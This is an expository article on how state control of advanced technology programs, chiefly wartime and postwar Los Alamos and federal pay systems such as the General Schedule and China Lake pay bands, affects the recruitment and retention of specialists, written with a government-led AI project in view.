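# Talent retention and safety culture in government-run advanced technology programs

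## State control and what it changes

State control of an advanced technology program is government authority over what the program does, who works on it and what it may publish. The state can have that authority without employing the scientists. Most American nuclear weapons designers work for contractors, but the government decides which weapons they design, which of them may see secret data and which findings they may publish. State programs produced atomic bombs, moon rockets and submarine reactors in the twentieth century, and proposals for a government-led AI project use these programs as models.

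The form of state control affects retention, meaning whether a program keeps the people whose skills it needs. It also affects safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether safety gets attention when it conflicts with schedule, cost or rank. State programs have a mixed record on both.

### Forms of state control

American practice offers six main forms, from the loosest to the tightest:

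| Form | Who employs the staff | Who sets pay | Who owns the results | Who can halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research contract | University or firm | The employer | Usually the contractor, with a free license for the state | Contracting officer |
| Federally funded research center | University, nonprofit or firm | The employer, largely outside federal pay rules | Usually the contractor, with a free license for the state | Contracting officer; the sponsoring agency can also decline to renew |
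| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | University or company | The employer, with agency approval | The state, for most weapons and naval reactor work | Contracting officer; in an emergency, any employee of the agency |
| Direct civil service | The state | Law and regulation | The state | Agency leadership |
| Military command | The armed service | Law, by rank | The state | The commander |
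| Seizure of a private firm | The firm, under state direction | The terms already in force, or the official in charge | The firm keeps its property but loses possession | The official in charge |

Under a research contract, the state buys a piece of work from a university or firm, and the scientist stays on that employer's payroll. In June 1941 the wartime research committee in Washington issued a $2,000 contract for five weeks of work on plutonium and neptunium at Berkeley, according to Seidel (1992), *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*. Contractors may generally keep ownership of their staff's inventions, but the government receives a permanent free license under *27.302 Policy*, the patent section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the US government's purchasing rules). The government can also require the owner to license an invention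 to others if it sits unused or a health or safety need goes unmet.

A federally funded research and development center is an organization that a contractor runs for a government sponsor over many years. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, it has access to government and supplier data that ordinary contractors do not, and may not use that access to compete with private firms. The rule also encourages long relationships, on the ground that continuity attracts good staff. Gallo (2026), in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces the form to World War II and to a belief, common then and now, that federal employment was too inflexible to recruit and keep scientists. Because the contractor is the employer, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. Agreements run for up to five years, but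 agencies can renew them. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Sandia and Los Alamos, both weapons laboratories, spent the most.

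Those two are also government-owned, contractor-operated laboratories, meaning that the state owns the site and sets the mission while the staff work for a university or company. Nuclear weapons factories that are not research centers run on the same type of contract, which dates from the Manhattan Project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted about 55,000 contractor employees and about 1,800 federal employees in the weapons complex in 2022. GAO's *Improvements Needed for Overseeing Contractor Workforce Recruitment and Retention Efforts* (2024) explains that the contractors do the hiring, but the federal agency reviews annual raises and any new benefit that would add cost or set a precedent. For example, one site had to request approval before it could offer paid paternity leave.

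Who may halt work at these laboratories depends on the danger involved. The *Stop Work and Shutdown Authority* clause in the contract for Brookhaven National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory on Long Island, reserves ordinary stoppages for the contracting officer, the federal official who administers the contract. Any Energy Department employee may stop work that presents an imminent danger to people or the environment. Stoppages can be expensive. Gallo reports that Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser accident partly blinded a student.

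In direct civil service, scientists work for the government rather than for a contractor. They are paid on public scales, the state generally owns what they invent on the job, and the head of the agency can order a project stopped. Under military command, soldiers and officers also cannot simply quit.

Seizure gives the state the widest legal power, but it may change daily work very little. In November 1944, *Executive Order 9496* (Roosevelt, 1944) authorized the Secretary of War to take over the plants of eight companies around Toledo, Ohio, where labor disputes had interrupted or threatened war production. Managers were to carry on as far as possible, existing terms of employment stayed in force, and the Army had to return each plant within 60 days of finding that production had recovered. In 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. His Commerce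 Secretary received the power to set terms of employment and made the company presidents operating managers for the government. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, but accepted that Congress could authorize such a seizure. Both presidents wanted to keep factories running through a labor dispute, and neither order dealt with patents or research staff, so these cases provide little evidence of what seizure would do to a laboratory.

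### The programs

The Manhattan Project was the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Its laboratories and factories passed to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1947 and later to the Department of Energy. Since 2000 a semi-independent agency within the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has run the weapons work.

NASA, the US civilian space agency, opened in 1958. Its own staff are civil servants, but private firms build most of its hardware, and the California Institute of Technology runs its Jet Propulsion Laboratory as a federally funded research center.

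Naval Reactors is the joint Navy and Energy Department office responsible for the nuclear reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. Admiral Hyman Rickover built it up from the late 1940s and led it until 1982. The office combines naval officers, civil servants and contractor-run laboratories under one director.

The Soviet bomb project began in 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. In August 1945 Stalin put it under a committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police. Many of the project's scientists lived in closed towns, and prisoners did much of the construction. The first test took place in August 1949.

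Britain began atomic bomb research early in the Second World War and then sent many of its scientists to join the American effort. After the US Congress ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946, the British government decided to build its own bomb. The mathematician William Penney led the design work as a civil servant, and Britain tested the weapon in October 1952.

### The University of California at Los Alamos

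Government control of American fission research tightened over three years. According to the Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, a government advisory committee took up the subject in October 1939. A civilian research committee absorbed that group in June 1940 and dropped its military members. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and put Leslie Groves, a Corps of Engineers officer, in charge the following month.

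By then laboratories from Washington to Stanford were running experiments under separate arrangements. John Manley, the physicist who coordinated them, later said it was "just impossible to try to run a railroad that way." Planners settled on a single remote laboratory, and Groves chose Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, to direct it.

Groves wanted the bomb designed in a military laboratory, but physicists whom Oppenheimer hoped to recruit, among them Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, balked at joining one. According to Seidel, the contract with the University of California was the compromise. In February 1943 Groves and James Conant, a senior civilian research official, set out its terms in a letter to Oppenheimer. The laboratory would start on a strictly civilian basis, and sometime after the end of 1943 its scientists and engineers would become commissioned officers.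 Bacher, who led the experimental physics division, submitted a resignation effective on the day of the change. The change never happened, and although soldiers with technical training joined the staff, the laboratory stayed under civilian direction.

The University had little say in setting up the laboratory. Groves and Oppenheimer had already chosen the site, the equipment and many of the staff when they negotiated with Robert Underhill, secretary of the University's governing board (the Regents). Neither Underhill nor the Regents learned what the laboratory was for. Underhill heard only that it would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. The University's president, Robert Gordon Sproul, speculated in public that the work might concern a death ray (Pelfrey, 2018, *History's Coils*). Groves needed an employer that scientists would find more comfortable than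 the Army or industry, because civilians could choose their jobs and most of the good physicists already had war work.

After the war the University tried to end its contract. In 1946 Sproul told the Regents that shedding "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico" would make him very happy. Underhill gave notice that the contract would end in June 1947, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked for another year. Then Ernest Lawrence, the University's most powerful physicist, began seeking Commission money for a new particle accelerator and urged the University to stay. In January 1948 Sproul and the Commission agreed in outline that the University would continue with only nominal responsibility and the Commission would take on the rest.

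Seidel concludes that the University ran the laboratory in name only, supplying purchasing and personnel services. A faculty committee reached a similar view in 1970, calling the University a "benevolent absentee landlord." Seidel wrote at Los Alamos and Pelfrey at Berkeley, and their admission of weak management is more credible because it reflected poorly on their own institution. Still, laboratory staff were legally University employees, so the Energy Department could not fire them. That lasted until 2006, when a company the University had formed with Bechtel and other private partners took over Los Alamos.

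### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman named two responses to an organization that goes wrong. People can leave, which is exit, or object from within, which is voice. When a school gets worse, for example, some parents move their children elsewhere and others complain to the head teacher. A complaint carries more weight when the parent could plausibly leave. But if the parents who care most are also the quickest to go, the school loses its sharpest critics and may keep getting worse. Bacher's post-dated resignation combined exit and voice, and it worked as an objection because a scientist of his standing could find other work.

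State control can weaken the threat to leave. A commissioned officer cannot resign at will, and residents of a Soviet closed town could not freely move away. Even civilian scientists in wartime America often needed their employer's consent to change projects, and Oppenheimer's recruiters did not get the physicist Donald Kerst released from the University of Illinois until August 1943. In peacetime the limit is usually narrower. A weapons designer may leave Los Alamos for a private company, but the state is the only lawful customer for weapons design, so leaving means giving up the specialty. Institutions can also find it hard to leave. Underhill warned Sproul in 1947 that the President himself might press the University to keep the contract.

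Secrecy restricts voice more directly, because an objection that depends on classified facts can lawfully go only to people cleared to hear them. In 1998 John Browne, the director of Los Alamos, testified to a congressional committee about security at the laboratory. He had known for a year that the FBI suspected a spy in the division that designed the weapons, but he faced a penalty if he said so. Pelfrey recounts that the FBI also forbade Browne to tell other University officials, including the president, Richard Atkinson. Atkinson learned of the suspect, Wen Ho Lee, about a day before the *New York Times* reported Lee's dismissal in March 1999. So although its contract made the University responsible for security, it had no chance to question how investigators were handling the case. Lee spent 278 days in jail and pleaded guilty to a single count of downloading classified information,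 and the judge said that the government's conduct had embarrassed the nation.

An employer outside the government can give its staff some protection. When Energy Secretary Bill Richardson demanded in front of television cameras that Browne fire a list of employees over the affair, Browne refused. That protection depends on who runs the laboratory, though. In 2002, Los Alamos managers fired two potential whistleblowers who had contacted the Energy Department about irregular business practices.

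### Limits of the evidence

Much of what outsiders know about state programs comes from investigations that followed an accident or a scandal. Gallo notes that high-profile incidents drive part of Congress's interest in the research centers. Nobody has a reason to investigate a safe laboratory or publish its internal memos, so good practice is much less well documented.

A scandal can also be much larger than the misconduct behind it. In 2002 and 2003 the press reported corrupt purchasing at Los Alamos, including an employee's supposed attempt to buy a Ford Mustang on a laboratory card. Pelfrey reports that audits of 170,000 transactions over almost four years found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in costs that the contract might not allow, against a purchasing budget of $120 million. The Mustang charge turned out to be a fraud by a car salesman. By then Browne had resigned, and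 the Energy Department soon opened the contract to competition.

The Manhattan Project is the most famous case but the hardest to generalize from, because it took place during a war. A group of Princeton physicists under Robert Wilson joined Los Alamos together in 1943, just after officials canceled the group's project. Wilson compared them to professional soldiers signing up as a unit. Recruits like these had few competing offers outside war work and a strong reason to want the bomb before Germany had it. Their willingness to live behind a fence on a mesa is weak evidence of how many specialists would accept similar terms in peacetime.

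There are very few programs to compare and almost no control groups. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each built their first atomic bomb under different political systems. When the American program passed to the Army, its budget, secrecy and urgency all grew at about the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of military control. Cases like these can show that something happens under state control, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

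Modern workforce data have the same weakness. GAO found no industry closely comparable to the weapons contractors, so it used professional and business services, where 58 to 65 percent of workers left their jobs each year from 2018 to 2023, compared with 5.3 to a little over 12 percent at the contractors. But the industry figure includes seasonal and short-term workers, and when one contractor counted its temporary staff, its rate more than doubled to about 25 percent. Comparing the same sites before and after a policy change is not much more reliable. Federal officials allowed the contractors a mid-year pay adjustment in 2022 and credited it when attrition fell from over 10 percent to around 8 percent in 2023, but attrition also fell across industry and the rest of the government that year.

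## Pay on public scales

The General Schedule, a single pay table, sets the salaries of most white-collar US government employees. It has 15 grades, each with ten steps. A personnel specialist assigns each job a grade based on a written description of its duties. Within a grade, an employee with acceptable ratings moves up one step a year for the first three raises, one every two years for the next three and one every three years for the last three. Going from the first step to the tenth takes 18 years and raises salary by about 30 percent.

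Salaries are higher in expensive cities, but the law caps them at the salary of a level IV official on the Executive Schedule, the scale for senior political appointees. The cap was $195,200 in 2025. Around San Francisco, employees in grade 15 reached it at the third step that year, so a physicist with 18 years in the top grade earned the same as one with two years. A small number of senior executives and scientists are on separate scales with somewhat higher limits.

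These rules compress pay at the top. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), wages varied less in the federal government than in private firms, even among workers with similar education and experience. The office thinks federal pay systems may be the reason, because they limit managers' salaries and make it harder for managers to reward the best staff or hold back the pay of the worst.

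### The gap with private employers

The same study compared what the government spent on wages and benefits for full-time civilian workers in 2022 with what private employers spent on workers with similar education, occupation, experience, location and employer size. It also accounted for veteran status and demographic traits such as sex, race and citizenship. The table shows how much more or less the government spent than private employers.

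| Highest qualification | Wages | Benefits | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | −29% | +1% | −22% |

For the most educated group, the difference in wages was $25 an hour. Better benefits made up for lower wages among workers with a bachelor's degree, but people with doctorates and professional degrees got about the same benefits in either sector. The benefit figures are less certain than the wage figures because much of the value lies in pensions that employees will collect years later, if they stay long enough. Such pensions encourage people to stay, but they are worth little to a scientist who plans to work in government only briefly. The wage gap had grown since the office's previous study, which covered 2011 to 2015, because the across-the-board raises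 Congress granted lagged private wage growth.

The comparison cannot show what a particular federal scientist would earn elsewhere. The Congressional Budget Office had no measure of motivation or natural ability. The true gap is larger than 29 percent if the government attracts unusually able people who care about the work, and smaller if the most able have already left for private firms.

The top category also averages physicians and lawyers together with physicists, so it is a poor guide to the pay gap for the few specialists a frontier program most needs. Their gap is probably wider than the average because federal pay varies less than private pay, and leading AI researchers can earn far more than either sector's average. The office counted employees of federal contractors as private workers, including the weapons designers at Los Alamos.

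### Ways around the scale

Governments that want to pay specialists more have exempted particular posts from the pay scale, offered bonuses, widened the scale or moved staff onto a contractor's payroll.

*Demonstration Projects and Alternative Personnel Systems*, a paper by the government's personnel office, lists exemptions in force in the early 2000s. The Treasury could fill up to 40 top posts at the tax agency for terms of up to four years, with total pay as high as the Vice President's salary. Defense laboratories shared 40 posts above grade 15 for scientists who were also managers. The Federal Aviation Administration matched its pay ranges to those of competing employers. Exemptions for a fixed number of posts can attract a few exceptional people, but they don't help the rest of a laboratory's staff. The paper also records complaints that different pay systems made agencies compete with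 one another and raised costs.

Managers have rarely used bonuses to recruit or keep particular people. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton studied the year to March 2006 in an evaluation for the Department of Commerce (2007). In a group of bureaus with 4,650 employees, five of 437 new hires received a recruitment payment, the largest about $6,000, and three employees received a retention payment. The rules allowed retention payments only for people who would otherwise retire or leave the federal government, so managers could not use them to stop a scientist from moving to another federal agency.

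Staff on a contractor's payroll are not paid on the General Schedule, but the government can still control their pay, as it did for scientists at Los Alamos during World War II.

### Salaries at wartime Los Alamos

An Army contracting officer could veto the salaries the University of California paid at Los Alamos. Salary policy was the greatest single personnel difficulty of the period, according to the laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961).

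The laboratory set scientists' pay by one of two rules. It paid some on the scale of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime research agency, based on their degrees and the years since earning them. Others kept their old salary under a principle of "no loss no gain." Professors, whose university pay normally covered ten months, received twelve-tenths of it. As a result, people with similar responsibilities could earn quite different amounts. Recruits from industry earned more than those from universities. Technicians without degrees, whom the laboratory had to hire at market rates, often earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

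In June 1943 the new personnel director, the physicist D. L. Hughes, proposed a salary scale with regular raises, although salaries above $400 a month would stay virtually frozen. The Army and the University did not approve it until February 1944, so the laboratory had no system of promotion in its first year. The contracting officer, Lt. Col. S. L. Stewart, would not allow even the annual raises in the research agency's scale, because the laboratory had no approved policy. Stewart worked in Los Angeles, where he was also needed for purchasing, and knew the laboratory's problems only in outline. Hawkins thought either an on-site contracting officer or a stronger personnel office would have solved the problem.

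In July 1944 Hughes's successor, C. D. Shane, took the job on the understanding that Stewart would veto only salaries that broke federal rules. Routine cases then went through quickly, but the two sides still disagreed about exceptions. The second volume of *Manhattan District History* (Truslow and Smith, 1961) explains that the laboratory treated the research agency's scale as an average, while Stewart's office treated it as a maximum. His office usually refused raises above it, even when federal wage controls would have allowed them.

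Soldiers in the laboratory had even less room for pay increases, because promotion in rank was the only material reward for good technical work. By May 1945, 29 percent of the men in the Army's technical detachment held college degrees. For several months, the detachment's commander and the laboratory had no settled policy on whom to promote.

The wage controls remained in force after the war, when other employers were eagerly making the scientists offers. The laboratory waived the rules case by case until a new scale took effect in February 1946. Some scientists stayed even though they could have earned more elsewhere. Later raises took so long to review that they were already too small when they took effect.

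Both volumes tell the story from the laboratory's side. Hawkins himself handled draft deferments and military staff there, and neither volume gives Stewart's account. Stewart was also applying national wage controls that bound other employers, so part of the trouble came from the war economy, and the scientists would have faced it at a private firm too. The long delays, however, arose from giving the veto to an officer 700 miles away.

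### Pay bands at China Lake and elsewhere

The best test of a different public pay system began in 1980. A 1978 law had authorized the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to suspend ordinary pay and hiring rules at selected agencies and study the results. According to OPM's *A Status Report on Personnel Demonstration Projects in the Federal Government* (2006), the Navy ran the first project at its weapons laboratory in China Lake, California, and at a second laboratory in San Diego.

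The Navy merged the General Schedule's grades into a few broad pay bands. Raises within a band depended on performance ratings rather than time served, and managers could classify jobs themselves and offer recruits higher starting salaries. The evaluators compared the two laboratories with sites that kept the General Schedule. Employees were not randomly assigned to the two systems, and the Navy introduced the changes together, so the personnel office accepts that the results cannot separate the effect of any one change from the rest.

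Over ten years, average salaries rose 2 to 3 percent more at the project's laboratories than at the comparison sites. Recruits started on higher pay but moved up more slowly than they would have on the General Schedule, where new employees often get a promotion every year. The personnel office judged that the laboratories kept more of their high performers and lost more of their low performers. More than 70 percent of employees supported the new system, and Congress extended it indefinitely in 1994.

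Other government laboratories copied the design. The National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted pay bands in 1988, and after eight years its average salaries were about 10 percent above comparable General Schedule pay because its managers had chosen to spend more to compete with private employers. Eight groups of defense laboratories followed between 1997 and 2002. Their average salaries grew by 3.7 percent a year from 1999 to 2004, compared with 3.3 percent for comparable federal employees. At the laboratories that converted first, the share of staff who agreed that pay depended on performance rose from 26 percent in 1996 to 65 percent in 2004.

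None of these increases comes close to closing a 29 percent wage gap. The Commerce Department began its own project in 1998 and built its pay bands from the General Schedule's pay tables. By the eighth year, 15 percent of participants had reached the top of their band and could rise no further without a promotion. Bands let a young scientist's pay rise faster, but bands built this way leave maximum pay about the same.

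### Who left the Commerce project

Pay by performance should make good employees more likely to stay and poor ones more likely to go. For the Commerce project's seventh year, the Office of Personnel Management reported departures by performance score:

| Performance score | Employees | Left during the year | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 1,392 | 30 | 2% |
| 80–89 | 2,049 | 59 | 3% |
| 70–79 | 435 | 23 | 5% |
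| 60–69 | 75 | 10 | 13% |
| 50–59 | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| 40–49 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Turnover is higher at each lower score level, as the project's designers hoped, but the 50 percent rate in the last row is based on only five departures. Most of the people who left had scored 80 or more, because most employees scored in that range.

According to Booz Allen's evaluation for the Department of Commerce, most employees in the comparison group were rated only pass or fail, so nobody can tell whether weak performers were just as quick to leave under the old system. The table also omits many departures. In the eighth year, only 134 of the 355 people who left the project had a valid score.

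Total turnover that year was 8 percent under the new system and 5 percent in the comparison group. The evaluators thought the higher turnover over the life of the project might reflect progress in shedding weak staff, but their figures give this little support. Only three employees with scores below 60 left in the eighth year, and all three retired. Of the ten who stayed, five had scored below 60 for two or three years in a row. Terminations made up a larger share of departures in the project (22 percent) than in the comparison group (8 percent), but that category also included expired appointments, layoffs and transfers to other agencies.

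The scores became less informative as more people got high marks, which made them a weaker basis for bonuses. Among the original participants, the average rose from 82.0 in the first year to 86.9 in the eighth, and by then a third of all participants scored 90 or more. Staff may have improved, but the evaluators thought managers had probably also become more generous.

The project did pay highly rated people more. Booz Allen followed a group of scientists and engineers who had started in the same part of the same pay band. Over eight years, those scoring 90 or more received $36,817 each in performance raises and bonuses, compared with $23,136 for the others.

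### How far to trust the results

The personnel office had an interest in favorable findings because it supervised the projects and recommended that the rest of the government consider their methods. It also did its own evaluation of China Lake, in 14 published reports. Its rules now require outside evaluators, but the agency under study pays them.

The Office of Personnel Management published several findings that weakened its own case for pay bands. It reported that bands cost slightly more than the General Schedule, and that no earlier evaluation had documented a direct effect on how well an organization did its job. Booz Allen also published the unfavorable turnover figures, though its summary is favorable.

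The projects give good evidence that a laboratory can adopt pay bands at modest cost and that staff come to accept them. The payroll figures are the most reliable part of the record because they come from personnel files. The evidence that bands keep the best scientists is weak because it depends on ratings by the same managers who ran the system.

The Defense Department then drew on the laboratory projects for its much larger National Security Personnel System, which combined pay bands with performance pay for a large part of the department's civilian workforce. Congress repealed it in 2009 after complaints from employees and unions. The laboratories had introduced their systems gradually and in consultation with staff, which was hard to do across the whole department.

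### Does higher pay drive out public spirit?

Some economists argue that low public salaries help the state select for public spirit, which is hard to measure in an interview. People who care about a public mission will accept less money to work on it, and people who care only about money will go elsewhere. If the state raises pay to the market rate, more applicants will want the job for the money, and some of them will work less conscientiously when nobody is checking.

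The objection is that low pay also selects against ability. Skilled people have better offers, so they give up more by taking a public job, and some who turn it down will be both skilled and public-spirited. The effect of raising pay depends on how much motivation the employer loses and how much ability it gains.

In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested how pay affects who applies for government jobs, using a Mexican program that was hiring community development agents for some of the country's poorest municipalities. The program advertised the same job at 106 recruitment sites, with a monthly salary of 5,000 pesos at some and 3,750 pesos at others. Applicants took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. Because the salaries were assigned to sites at random, differences between the two groups of applicants can be attributed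 to pay.

The higher salary attracted applicants who scored better on the intelligence test and had earned more in earlier jobs. They were also at least as inclined toward public service as applicants at the lower-paid sites, so there was no sign that higher pay discouraged motivated people from applying. The program then made job offers at random among qualified applicants, and those offered the higher salary were more likely to accept. Candidates were less willing to take posts that were far away or in troubled municipalities, but higher pay partly made up for this, which is relevant to state programs with laboratories in remote places.

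The experiment is a limited guide to advanced technology programs. It measured motivation with a questionnaire, and people applying for a public job have a reason to sound public-spirited. The jobs required no scarce technical skill, and even the higher salary was modest. The study also measured who applied and who accepted, not how well they worked.

A later experiment in Uganda found the opposite effect on motivation. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno varied what potential applicants heard about the likely earnings of a new type of village health worker. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated people, the kind of worker who stayed longer and performed better. Applicants knew little about the job and took high earnings as a sign that it did less for the community. A well-known laboratory with a clear mission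 should have less of this problem because recruits already know its purpose. The problem could be worse for a new state program that cannot tell recruits what they will work on.

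## Why specialists join, stay and leave

Pay is only one reason specialists take or leave government jobs. They also consider how urgent the mission is, who their colleagues will be, what equipment they will have, whether they can publish and where their families will live, and some feel an obligation to help. These motives are hard to separate because they usually change together. Los Alamos in 1945 is a rare exception. Japan's surrender in August ended the urgent mission, but the place, the equipment and, at first, the people stayed the same.

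### Recruiting for Los Alamos

According to the Nuclear Museum's account, adapted from an article by Seidel, Oppenheimer told Conant in January 1943 that Bacher was the only man he had approached who had agreed to come. Rabi turned Oppenheimer down and served only as a consultant.

When Wilson's group agreed to leave Princeton for Los Alamos, nobody told Henry Smyth, the professor in charge of them, and he complained to Conant. From then on, Conant got the consent of any department head or laboratory director likely to object before Oppenheimer approached the scientist. If the scientist hesitated, Conant or Groves wrote to explain how important this sacrifice was to the war, but some still refused.

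Scientists recruited to Los Alamos had reasons to hesitate. Oppenheimer later recalled that the idea of "disappearing into the desert for an indeterminate period" disturbed many of them and their families. Atomic Archive's *Living at Los Alamos*, which reproduces the laboratory's own history, describes the living conditions. Staff could not travel more than 100 miles from the site or visit relatives, and censors read their mail. The first plans assumed 30 scientists, but in December 1942 the Army ordered housing for about 300 people, and construction crews alone soon pushed the population to 1,500. Early arrivals lived on crowded ranches around Santa Fe and ate box lunches, which did not arrive if the delivery car broke down.

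To offset the hardship, Oppenheimer could offer scientists an important problem and excellent colleagues. Recruiters could tell scientists what the laboratory was for, but technicians and clerks had to accept jobs without knowing the location or purpose, and their posts were the hardest to fill. Everyone faced the same isolation, so the difference suggests that knowing the mission made hardship easier to accept. However, technicians also had worse housing and could easily find other war jobs.

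Scientists also wanted to be able to discuss their work with one another. In March 1943 Oppenheimer invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference at Los Alamos, explaining that earlier work had been so compartmentalized that everyone would gain from a thorough discussion (Oppenheimer, 1943, *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*). The Army usually showed each group only what it needed, but at Los Alamos it allowed free discussion inside the fence in return for stricter controls on outside contact. Many scientists were willing to give up a good deal of personal freedom to be able to talk openly with their colleagues.

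The groups brought their own equipment, including a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) borrowed from Harvard and other accelerators from Wisconsin and Illinois, so experiments began much earlier than they otherwise could have. Oppenheimer also supported his staff in small disputes. When Wilson pointed out that the cyclotron's power cables were too thin, the colonel in charge of the building refused to replace them. Oppenheimer wrote to Groves, and the Army eventually sent the colonel to the South Pacific.

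Oppenheimer thought that excitement, devotion and patriotism had won out over the hardships, because almost everyone knew that the job, "if it were achieved, would be part of history." He was recalling a project he had directed successfully, and he was describing the people who came. Those who refused left much less evidence of their reasons.

### The departures of 1945 and 1946

In their official history of the next sixteen months, Truslow and Smith describe how the end of the war affected different groups of staff. Professors on leave could not all go straight back, because the war had ended just as the academic year began. In the meantime, industrial firms and universities rebuilding their departments made them offers. Young scientists with new doctorates had spent almost their whole careers in government laboratories and were unsure what they wanted. Graduate students had started families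 and lost touch with their studies, and had to decide whether to finish their degrees. Technicians and clerks wanted a more normal life now that the patriotic pressure had gone, and soldiers wanted to leave the army.

Many of these people were going back to careers the war had interrupted, and better conditions at Los Alamos would not have kept them. Others might have stayed if they had known what the laboratory was going to do. One of its most senior members wanted to abandon it and leave it as a monument. Some staff wanted only peaceful research, while others thought weapons work had to continue. Congress had not yet decided who would control atomic energy. Technical work almost stopped for some months.

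All eight wartime division leaders had left by early February 1946:

| Wartime division | Leader | Date left | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordnance engineering | J. R. Zacharias | November 1, 1945 | Roger Warner |
| Chemistry and metallurgy | Joseph Kennedy | December 20, 1945 | Eric Jette |
| Chemistry and metallurgy | Cyril Smith | January 2, 1946 | Eric Jette |
| Physics (F Division) | Enrico Fermi | December 31, 1945 | John Manley |
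| Theoretical physics | Hans Bethe | January 2, 1946 | George Placzek |
| Bomb physics (G Division) | Robert Bacher | January 15, 1946 | Darol Froman |
| Explosives | George Kistiakowsky | January 17, 1946 | Max Roy |
| Physics (R Division) | Robert Wilson | February 8, 1946 | John Manley |

Most of them had handed over their divisions before they left, and nearly all the successors had long experience at the laboratory.

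Sources differ on how quickly the rest of the staff shrank. Atomic Archive's *After Trinity*, from the same laboratory history, reports that the staff had fallen from 3,000 to nearly 1,000 by October 1945. That date is probably too early, because on October 1 the incoming director, Norris Bradbury, told senior staff that about 3,000 people still worked in technical activities. He proposed cutting the work to about a third of its wartime scale within three to six months.

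Bradbury based that target on housing. Los Alamos had about 488 family homes, which could hold some 600 workers if a quarter of the wives also had jobs. Another 500 unmarried workers could live in dormitories. Soldiers had lived in barracks, but the civilians who replaced them would want homes for their families. Bradbury doubted that Groves would build more. The laboratory had therefore planned for much of the decline, and only part of it was a failure to retain staff.

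Living conditions drove some people away. Residents resented an employer based in California and an Army that ran the town, and during the winter of 1945–46 the water ran short. In February the pipes froze for several weeks, and residents collected water in buckets and pans from tank trucks that brought it up from the Rio Grande. Truslow and Smith say the shortage hastened the exodus, but they do not say the same of the radiation accidents that killed Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin. Their view of the shortage is a judgment from inside the laboratory, made without a survey of why people left.

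### How Bradbury kept the laboratory going

Bradbury, a Stanford physicist and naval reserve officer, became director on October 17, 1945. He agreed to serve for six months, or until Congress passed a law on atomic energy, but stayed for 25 years. In his October 1 talk he said the laboratory should give its future owners the best possible project. It would keep developing and stockpiling weapons until it was clear that it could stop, though he hoped nobody would use them again. He did not promise that the plan would succeed, warning that the new law might create a commission no good scientist would work for and that many people would rather not learn secrets they could not use at a university.

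Bradbury told the staff that he would not appeal to duty or patriotism. Anyone who felt an obligation was welcome to act on it, but the laboratory was now "just another employer" and had to compete. He asked only the senior people to stay until they could see how their groups would carry on without them.

Bradbury first competed for scientists by offering them interesting work. Each division was to set up fundamental research, even if it was only distantly related to nuclear energy, because good scientists would not stay without intellectual stimulation. The laboratory bought the borrowed cyclotron and two of the borrowed accelerators. It could not buy another accelerator from Wisconsin, so it began to build a larger one. Bradbury also wanted more test explosions, partly because they gave people a goal, and suggested that another one "might even be FUN."

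Bradbury promised to adjust salaries before people threatened to leave. If someone got an outside offer, the laboratory would make one counteroffer at most. It also put staff who wanted to leave in touch with employers, and encouraged people without degrees to go and finish them, hoping to rehire the good ones later. The new pay scale of February 1946 helped.

Scientists could not publish their work during the war, and afterward they could publish some of it, but most stayed secret. In June 1946 the laboratory set up a group to review its reports for release. By the end of the year the group had sent about 320 through the process, and the Manhattan Project's declassification office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had approved about 250. Journals had accepted or published only about 50 of those. The reviewers kept back some 700 other reports.

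Bradbury also kept in touch with people who had left. Some wanted nothing more to do with weapons, but more were willing to help, and the laboratory brought them back as paid consultants. Fifty-seven outsiders, including consultants and staff from other Manhattan Project laboratories, came to a six-day conference in August 1946. A laboratory can use consultants to keep some access to experts it cannot persuade to live there.

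Groves addressed the uncertainty about the site in a letter of January 4, 1946, telling Bradbury that Los Alamos would remain for at least the next few years. He promised permanent housing, better recreation for single people and a year-round water supply of 100 gallons per person per day. The law limited the cost of each house to $7,500, so the new homes could not be lavish. The pipes froze a month later, before most of the improvements were made.

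Groves also moved some production work elsewhere, arranging for weapons assembly at a base near Albuquerque and having Monsanto make components in Ohio, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos After the War*. In August 1946 six laboratory leaders asked Bradbury to go much further and give up all routine production. Their statement, published in Meade's *The Postwar Laboratory* (2016), drew on a conference of about 35 group and division leaders. They argued that researchers would do factory work with enthusiasm in wartime, when every week counted, but not in peacetime, and that a laboratory with a broad research program could attract and hold the best people. The six were researchers recommending the work they preferred, but they were also predicting how they and their colleagues, whom the laboratory needed to keep, would behave.

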